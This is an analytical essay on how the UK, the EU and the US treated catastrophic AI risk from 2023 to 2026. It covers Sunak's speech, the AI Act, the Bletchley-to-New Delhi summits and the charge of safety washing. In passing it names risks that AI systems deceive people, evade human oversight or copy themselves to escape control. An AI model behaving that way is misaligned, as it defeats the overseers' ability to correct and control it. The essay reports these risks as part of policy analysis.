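Sunak talked about catastrophe sooner and more openly than Biden. On 24 May 2023, six days before the CAIS statement, he met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and their joint statement listed existential threats among the risks they had discussed. When the CAIS statement came out, he said that people would be concerned by such reports and that he wanted to reassure them that the government was looking at the matter very carefully. He talked about guardrails and raising the subject with allies, but he didn't mention a law.

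Sunak's main speech came on 26 October at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, a week before the Bletchley summit. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), he warned that AI could make it easier to build chemical and biological weapons. He also said that humanity might lose control of AI completely in "the most unlikely but extreme cases", and quoted the CAIS statement in support. He added that people did not need to lose sleep over this risk, that he didn't want to be alarmist, and that some experts thought it would never happen. He argued that leaders should act anyway, because the consequences would be so serious if the warnings proved right and because many of the biggest AI developers were giving them.

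Sunak planned for the government itself to learn to test AI, through a new AI Safety Institute, so that companies were no longer "marking their own homework". He did not propose regulation. "The UK's answer is not to rush to regulate", he said, partly because he believed in innovation as a matter of principle and partly because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. He also took what he called the highly unusual step of publishing the government's analysis of the risks, including an assessment by the intelligence agencies.

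Sunak's speech is probably the clearest case in 2023 of a head of government raising the possibility of human extinction from AI without looking foolish. It is much weaker as evidence about policy, because he argued against binding rules and indicated that the government did not plan to pass a law about the risk.

He did attach money. The government had put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced AI, which he claimed was more than any other country had spent on AI safety. Other sums in the speech give a sense of proportion:

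| Purpose | Amount Sunak mentioned |
|---|---|
| Taskforce on AI safety | £100 million |
| AI for treating diseases that had been incurable | A further £100 million |
| A supercomputer | Almost £1 billion |
| Quantum computers | £2.5 billion |

The safety money also predated the alarm over extinction. Sunak's government announced it in April 2023, before Hinton left Google, and it was originally meant partly to help Britain build and adopt advanced AI of its own. The taskforce turned towards safety over the summer, under the investor Ian Hogarth. So the CAIS statement can't have prompted the funding, although it may have influenced how the government used it.

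### What Labour kept

The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The Conservative government said it would continue the funding every year until 2030 if the institute could show that it needed the money. Labour won the July 2024 election and kept the institute running, even though it was cutting other technology projects. In August it shelved an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh, which it revived the following year.

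In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on freedom of speech. This seems to have made the government's commitment more specific, though many people took the new name as a retreat. Sunak had wanted the institute to study everything from bias and misinformation to "the most extreme risks of all", and Kyle dropped the milder risks. The institute kept working on loss of control, and in July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research. It was still testing unreleased American models in September 2026.

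The institute has no legal power over any company. Sunak boasted that developers had "trusted the UK with privileged access to their models", but they can withdraw that access whenever they like. Labour has honoured Sunak's commitment to an institute, and it also promised legislation. Its 2024 manifesto proposed binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, and the new government repeated the aim that July in the King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for legislation. More than two years later there was no bill, and the government's AI policy update of 7 September 2026 did not list one.

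### Von der Leyen and the AI Act

Von der Leyen quoted the CAIS statement on 13 September 2023, six weeks before Sunak did, in her annual address to the European Parliament in Strasbourg (*2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*). AI took up a few minutes of the speech, which also covered climate, farming, trade and Ukraine. She first listed what AI would do for healthcare, productivity and the climate. She then told members not to underestimate "the very real threats" and read out the statement, which she attributed to hundreds of developers, academics and experts. She said AI was advancing faster than even its developers had anticipated, which left "a narrowing window of opportunity to guide this technology responsibly". Miotti and Wasil used nearly the same image the following month.

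Von der Leyen did not tell Parliament what she thought of the risk of extinction, and little of what she said next was about it. Her "number one priority" was for AI to develop in a "human-centric, transparent and responsible way". She urged Parliament and the member states to adopt the AI Act as soon as possible. She also proposed an international scientific panel on AI, modelled on the one for climate change, as Sunak would in October. The only new AI programme she announced would help people build AI rather than restrain them, by letting start-ups train their models on Europe's public supercomputers.

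In the same speech, von der Leyen committed the Commission to investigating Chinese subsidies for electric cars, a legal procedure that has deadlines and can lead to tariffs, as it did in 2024. No comparable procedure followed from her quotation of the CAIS statement. The AI Act was already in "trilogues", the closed negotiations in which Parliament, the member states and the Commission agree on a law's final text, and the next round was due on 2 October (Mangin, *Ursula von der Leyen announces forthcoming initiative*).

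EU negotiators reached a deal on the AI Act in December 2023, and it entered into force in August 2024. Most of the law concerns particular uses of AI, such as recruitment or policing, but one chapter covers general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their products. Since 2 August 2025, developers of these models have had to keep technical documentation, publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law.

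The Act imposes stricter duties on developers of models that pose what it calls systemic risk. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order, poses such a risk. The developer must notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. A code of practice from July 2025 sets out how to comply. It singles out four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must obey the Act whether or not they sign the code. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

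For the first year the Commission could not punish anyone who broke these rules. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It's too early to say whether the Commission will use these powers against a large American developer.

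An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, some by 16 months to December 2027 and others by 12 months to August 2028. The dates for the rules on general-purpose models did not change, so Europe was enforcing its rules on the most powerful models before many of its rules on ordinary harmful uses took effect. There is no sign that fear of extinction caused this pattern, though people who called extinction a distraction in 2023 might have predicted it. Companies had complained that the high-risk duties were burdensome and that the technical standards for meeting them were not ready.

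### What was already under way

Much of what leaders pointed to in 2023 was older than the supposed shift:

- Von der Leyen reminded Parliament that she had promised a law on AI when she sought the presidency, in 2019. The Commission published its proposal in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT.
- Jean-Pierre answered the pause letter by citing a document from October 2022.
- A British strategy paper of 2021 had already said that the government took the long-term risk of unaligned AGI seriously, so even the worry about losing control was not new in Whitehall.

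In all three places, the part of the policy that dealt with catastrophic risk was new in 2023, although a sceptic could say that the governments had merely added a quotation to existing plans. The older plans dealt mainly with everyday harms. The American blueprint of 2022 was about civil rights and privacy. The Commission's proposal of 2021 had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Member states added some in their negotiating position of December 2022, which they had largely drafted before ChatGPT came out, and Parliament added more in June 2023. The separate tier for the most powerful models emerged only in the last negotiations that autumn, over the objections of France, Germany and Italy, which wanted developers to regulate themselves. The American reporting duty and the British institute date from the same few months.

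This supports the strategists' case more than the speeches do, but it does not settle who deserves the credit. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made it obvious that a law about separate uses of AI would miss the most important products, whatever anyone thought about extinction. But advocates did work for the European rules. Leicht writes that their main aim in Brussels was to include general-purpose models, and that they ended up defending the whole Act at the last minute alongside civil society groups whose other demands were unpopular with industry and the right. He thought this alliance would hurt them later.

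### An order, an institute and a law

| | Executive Order 14110 | British AI institute | AI Act's rules for the most powerful models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty on developers | To report | None | To test, reduce risks and report, on pain of fines |
| Who can end it | A president, alone | A minister, alone | Parliament and the member states, on a proposal from the Commission |
| What a successor did | Revoked it on his first day | Kept and renamed it | No successor yet |
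| Autumn 2026 | Gone | Working | Enforceable since August |

Whether the measures survived mostly matched their legal form, as one would expect from the test of entrenchment. The British institute is a partial exception, because a minister could have closed it almost as easily as Trump cancelled Biden's order. But it imposed no costs on companies, so nobody had much reason to campaign against it. Biden's reporting duty did impose small costs, and it drew opposition before it had produced much of value. A measure may last longer because it binds nobody, so survival alone is a poor guide to how much a government cares.

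The European rules have the best prospects, but unlike the British and American commitments, they haven't been through a change of political leadership. The opposing party took power in Britain in 2024 and in the United States in 2025, while von der Leyen won a second term and still heads the Commission. European law can also be changed fairly quickly. The Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties in November 2025, and the delay became law eight months later. A Commission that wanted to loosen the rules for the most powerful models could use the same procedure.

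The speeches would have been a poor guide to what the governments did. A ranking of the three governments by what their leaders said about extinction in 2023 would have put Britain first, but Britain is the only one of the three that has never placed a legal duty on the developers of the most powerful models. Sunak and von der Leyen also quoted the same sentence from a campaign group within six weeks of each other, so their remarks are closer to one signal than to two.

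## What did invitations to the Bletchley summit show?

A week after Sunak quoted the CAIS statement at the Royal Society, the organisation that wrote it had a seat at his AI Safety Summit. People who worried about catastrophic risk had some reason to value the seat more than the quotation, because officials who invite a group to meet ministers are treating its staff as experts, while a speechwriter can quote a group the government would never consult. Places were also scarce. Matt Clifford, an investor who helped to plan the event, expected about 100 attendees because Bletchley Park was small and the organisers wanted a focused meeting, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). About 150 people came.

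The agenda also seemed to be evidence. A minister may look eccentric for raising the loss of human control over AI at an ordinary meeting, but not at one where the host government has put the subject on the programme.

Neither signal had a baseline, because no government had held such a summit before. A host also gives up almost nothing by inviting a researcher. And a few organisers working for one prime minister can draw up a guest list that the rest of the government would not have chosen.

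### The guest list

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) list of confirmed attendees, updated the day before the summit, has 120 entries besides Britain itself.

| Type of guest | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | 27 | United States, China, India, Kenya |
| Companies and related bodies | 40 | OpenAI, Meta, Tencent, techUK |
| Universities and their institutes | 17 | Stanford, Birmingham, Singapore |
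| Other research and civil-society bodies | 29 | Ada Lovelace Institute, RAND Corporation |
| International organisations | 7 | United Nations, European Commission |

Nine of the 120 were well known for working on catastrophic risk from AI or funding such work. The Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute had organised the two open letters. The Alignment Research Center and Apollo Research studied whether AI systems might deceive people or escape their control. Conjecture was an alignment company headed by Connor Leahy. Three others worked mainly on policy: the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, and Concordia AI, which is based in Beijing. Open Philanthropy was a large funder of the field.

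The nine made up less than 8% of the list, but seven of them were among the 29 research and civil-society bodies that were not universities. That is about a quarter of that group, a large share for a small field. Half of the 40 companies and related bodies had their headquarters in the United States, as UKTN reported in *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). The companies far outnumbered those warning about their products.

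The Future of Life Institute and Leahy's company were on the guest list, which shows that calling for a halt did not disqualify a group from attending. This is better evidence about the Overton window than the number of safety groups on the list, since many worried people had avoided calling for one for fear that they would no longer be listened to. MIRI and Control AI were not on the list, but that doesn't show that Britain turned them away, because the list covers those who had agreed to come, not everyone who received or wanted an invitation.

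### Those who felt left out

On 30 October, more than 100 organisations and individuals complained to Sunak in an open letter. The signatories included the American and British trade union federations and Amnesty International. According to *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023), they said the summit had marginalised the communities and workers most affected by AI. They objected to a "closed door event" about remote existential risks, at which the companies building the systems would help shape the rules. Their examples of urgent harms were algorithms that fire workers and lenders that profile people by postcode. ARTICLE 19's *UK AI safety must start with protecting human rights at home* called the guest list "far from inclusive".

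The complaint was partly right, because the guest list included no trade union. But it did include the AI Now Institute and Mozilla, which had both signed the letter, and the Algorithmic Justice League. The organisers had included people who thought extinction was a distraction, though in a smaller role than they wanted.

The letter is also evidence that the invitations were significant. More than 100 organisations were unlikely to protest about a meeting they thought unimportant, and their main objection to the agenda was that it concentrated on catastrophic risk.

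### Inviting China

Sunak's invitation to China drew the most criticism. According to Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023), his critics included members of his own party. Liz Truss, his predecessor as prime minister, wrote to ask him to reconsider. Dao Insights reported that Iain Duncan Smith, another former Conservative leader, compared the decision to "letting the cat in with canaries". Sunak said it was "absolutely the right thing to do", and China sent Wu Zhaohui, its vice minister of science and technology.

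Sunak invited China despite objections from his own side because he thought that no serious strategy for AI could leave out one of the leading AI powers. This suggests that he took the danger seriously, since he could have got publicity with less trouble by inviting only allied countries. However, the objections were about China rather than AI, and his deputy, Oliver Dowden, soon explained that Britain had not invited China to some of the sessions.

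### Three roundtables out of four

The organisers chose to concentrate on misuse, such as an attacker using AI to make a biological weapon, and loss of control over advanced systems. They described both dangers in an introductory paper, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit*. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) programme for the first day had four roundtables on risks, followed by four on what companies, national governments, the international community and scientists should do. Three of the four risk roundtables were relevant to catastrophic risk. The table gives one or two points from each, from the chairs' summaries in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023).

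| Session | Chair | Points from the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | François-Philippe Champagne, Canadian minister | GPT-4 and similar systems make cyber, biological and chemical attacks slightly easier |
| Unpredictable advances | Yi Zeng, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Developers should test new models in secure conditions; nobody can withdraw a dangerous open model |
| Loss of control | Josephine Teo, Singaporean minister | Current models pose no existential risk; nobody can yet rule it out for future ones |
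| AI in society | Marietje Schaake, Stanford University | Governments should make better use of the laws they have on privacy and liability |

Schaake's summary also includes the phrase "existential threat", but there it refers to the threat to democracy, human rights and equality. People who wanted more attention for present harms had begun to use the vocabulary of those they disagreed with.

Teo's summary contains the most surprising passage. Participants thought that near-term restrictions on some aspects of advanced AI development, "or potentially even a pause", might be suitable. Seven months earlier, people in the White House press room had laughed when Doocy asked about Yudkowsky's call for a halt. A pause was now an option in the official record of a session chaired by a cabinet minister.

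However, the summaries do not name speakers. If someone from the Future of Life Institute suggested the pause, the passage shows only that an invited campaigner repeated the campaign's request. The British government also said that it was publishing the summaries as chair of the summit, not as a statement of its own policy.

The session on national policy was less bold than its programme suggested. Licensing was a listed topic, but the summary doesn't mention it and contains only general remarks about regulation and innovation going hand in hand. Ana Valdivia, a lecturer quoted in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on outcomes of UK AI Safety Summit* (2023), thought the eight summaries strongly supported regulation, while Sunak was arguing that it was too early for Britain to legislate.

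The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that some participants proposed turning voluntary commitments into law, testing models during training, and, in some circumstances, presuming a model dangerous until its developer proves it safe. Participants saw "a narrow window" for decisive action but agreed to leave these proposals to the next summits, in South Korea and France.

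### What the Bletchley Declaration said and required

On the summit's first day, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States, China and India, agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. New Zealand attended but joined only in October 2024. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) states, "There is potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The signatories attributed this potential to the most significant capabilities of the most advanced models. They did not mention extinction, and described loss of control only as "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

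It was still notable that so many governments signed the declaration, including China and the United States, which agree on few texts about technology. A year earlier, catastrophic risk from AI had mostly been a subject for researchers and campaigners. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, thought the number and importance of the signatories were very good and hoped that agreements "with teeth" would follow.

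The Bletchley Declaration set no limit on AI development and contained no enforceable commitments. Its signatories resolved to cooperate on advanced AI to "identify, understand and as appropriate act", to support an international research network, and to meet again in 2024. They encouraged companies to be open about how they would measure and reduce dangers, and recognised that governments should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation.

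On the second day, a smaller group of countries, without China, reached a slightly firmer agreement with leading companies that governments should help to test new models before release. But the promises in the UK government's *Safety Testing Chair's Statement of Session Outcomes* (2023) are about what governments "will plan to" do, such as sharing results and working towards common methods.

Miotti and Wasil had hoped for a lot from the Bletchley summit, but it fell short of what they had called adequate. The participants neither acknowledged an extinction risk nor agreed to limit the most advanced AI. Government testing went slightly further than leaving companies to govern themselves, but companies could still refuse it.

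### Seoul: a shorter title and stronger wording

South Korea and Britain hosted the next meeting on 21 and 22 May 2024. They left "safety" out of the name, calling it the AI Seoul Summit, and added innovation and inclusivity to the themes. Safety was still "front and centre of the agenda", according to eNCA's *Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at Seoul summit*, and the wording on catastrophe became more exact.

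At the AI Seoul Summit, ten countries and the European Union signed the leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the Union signed a longer ministerial statement the next day (the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists both). Governments at Bletchley had agreed only that a danger might exist, but the ministers in Seoul agreed to develop shared thresholds for "severe risks", meaning levels of capability that would be unacceptable without safeguards. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, these risks could include AI that helps someone obtain chemical or biological weapons, or that evades human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself.

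Sixteen companies made a related promise. Each would publish a safety framework with risk thresholds it set itself, and would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below them. The companies faced no penalty for ignoring the thresholds, but the promise did at least describe a circumstance in which a company should stop.

China came to the ministers' meetings but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

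### Paris and New Delhi

The third meeting, the AI Action Summit, took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. Its main themes were AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. In the final statement, on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada, governments listed priorities such as narrowing digital divides and supporting open models. HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* quotes a line on making AI "safe, secure and trustworthy", but the text no longer referred to catastrophic harm or to the thresholds that ministers had promised in Seoul.

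ThePrint counted 58 countries among the first signatories of the summit's statement, along with the European Union and the African Union. China signed, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. The British government instead complained that the statement was unclear about global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. Britain's refusal is therefore poor evidence that it had lost interest in severe risks.

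A year later India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) calls it a "decisive shift" from theoretical hazards to spreading AI's benefits. The summit's declaration, which the Embassy of India in Belgrade reproduced as *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), covers access to computing, economic growth, skills, science and energy use. It doesn't contain the words "risk" or "safety", whereas the Bletchley Declaration uses "risk" or "risks" more than 15 times.

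In New Delhi, governments kept one phrase from Bletchley but weakened it. At Bletchley, they affirmed that deepening their understanding of "these potential risks" was "especially urgent". In New Delhi, they noted that deepening their understanding of "the potential security aspects" of AI "remains important".

| | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
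| Title | AI Safety Summit | AI Seoul Summit | AI Action Summit | AI Impact Summit |
| Wording on catastrophe | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "Severe risks", including AI that evades oversight | None | None |
| Countries signing | 28 | 27 (ministers) | 58 at first | 87 |
| Major powers not signing | None | China | United States, Britain | None |

Nobody seems to have published a count of safety organisations at the later summits to compare with Bletchley's. Such a count would mean less anyway, because New Delhi attracted hundreds of thousands of participants, and attending an event that large shows very little compared with being one of the 150 people the host chose to invite to Bletchley.

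### What continued

The agenda faded within 15 months of Bletchley, but some of the work the summit started continued. Britain had commissioned Bengio to lead a report on the science of AI safety, with an advisory panel from the participating countries. His group published an interim version just before the Seoul summit, the first full International AI Safety Report in January 2025, and a second edition in February 2026. The International AI Safety Report reviews the evidence on dangers including biological weapons and loss of control, but does not recommend policies. It gives governments a common account of the evidence, though they don't have to act on it.

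The signatories at Bletchley had also resolved to support a network of researchers on advanced AI. A smaller group agreed in Seoul to a statement of intent on cooperation in safety science, one of the three documents that the Australian government (2024) describes. The resulting network of national institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. In December 2025 it dropped the word "safety" from its name, as the British and American institutes had done, but its members kept working together on how to test models.

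Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026), and the United Arab Emirates will host one in 2028, according to Swissinfo. Geneva's two priorities are AI as a driver of prosperity and AI's "trustworthy, responsible and safe use", so the word "safe" is back. But the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) contains nothing about catastrophic risk or loss of control, although the council issued it three weeks after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face hack.

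The summit series fits Downs's pattern of institutions outliving the interest that created them, but it is an odd case because the meetings continued while their original subject nearly disappeared from them. The summits' less visible products, a report and a group of testing offices, stayed closer to that subject.

### Was it safety washing?

"Safety washing", a term modelled on "greenwashing", means talking about safety to gain credit without accepting any restraint. The accusation is that governments and companies used the summits to look responsible. They put off the stricter proposals made at Bletchley, then held meetings that barely discussed them. Companies appeared beside heads of government and made promises that nobody could enforce.

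The company pledges in New Delhi fit the charge quite well. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described them as "a pair of safety commitments". One was to share information about how people use AI, to help governments understand AI's effect on jobs. The other was to test systems better in different languages and cultures. Both may be worthwhile, but neither would stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, whereas the Seoul promise might.

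The charge that governments use talk of safety as a disguise fits the declaration less well, because the text never mentions safety. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) noted that the declaration contained no concrete commitments. By then most governments seem to have openly set safety aside.

Defenders of the broader agenda can point to the countries that signed the declaration in New Delhi. All the members of the G7 group of rich democracies signed, as Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) pointed out, and so did China. Most countries have no company building the most advanced AI, and their governments have more immediate reasons to care about access, skills and jobs. A summit that covers those subjects gives them a reason to come, and if a disaster makes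 them want rules, they will already have somewhere to negotiate.

This is a reasonable case for keeping the forum, but a weaker one for dropping catastrophic risk from its agenda. Hosts invited more countries over time, so some of the increase in signatures would have happened whatever the text contained. The United States and Britain did not sign the Paris statement, despite the broader agenda. And China, India, Kenya, Brazil and the United States had all accepted a sentence about catastrophic harm at Bletchley, so that sentence alone can't have kept countries away.
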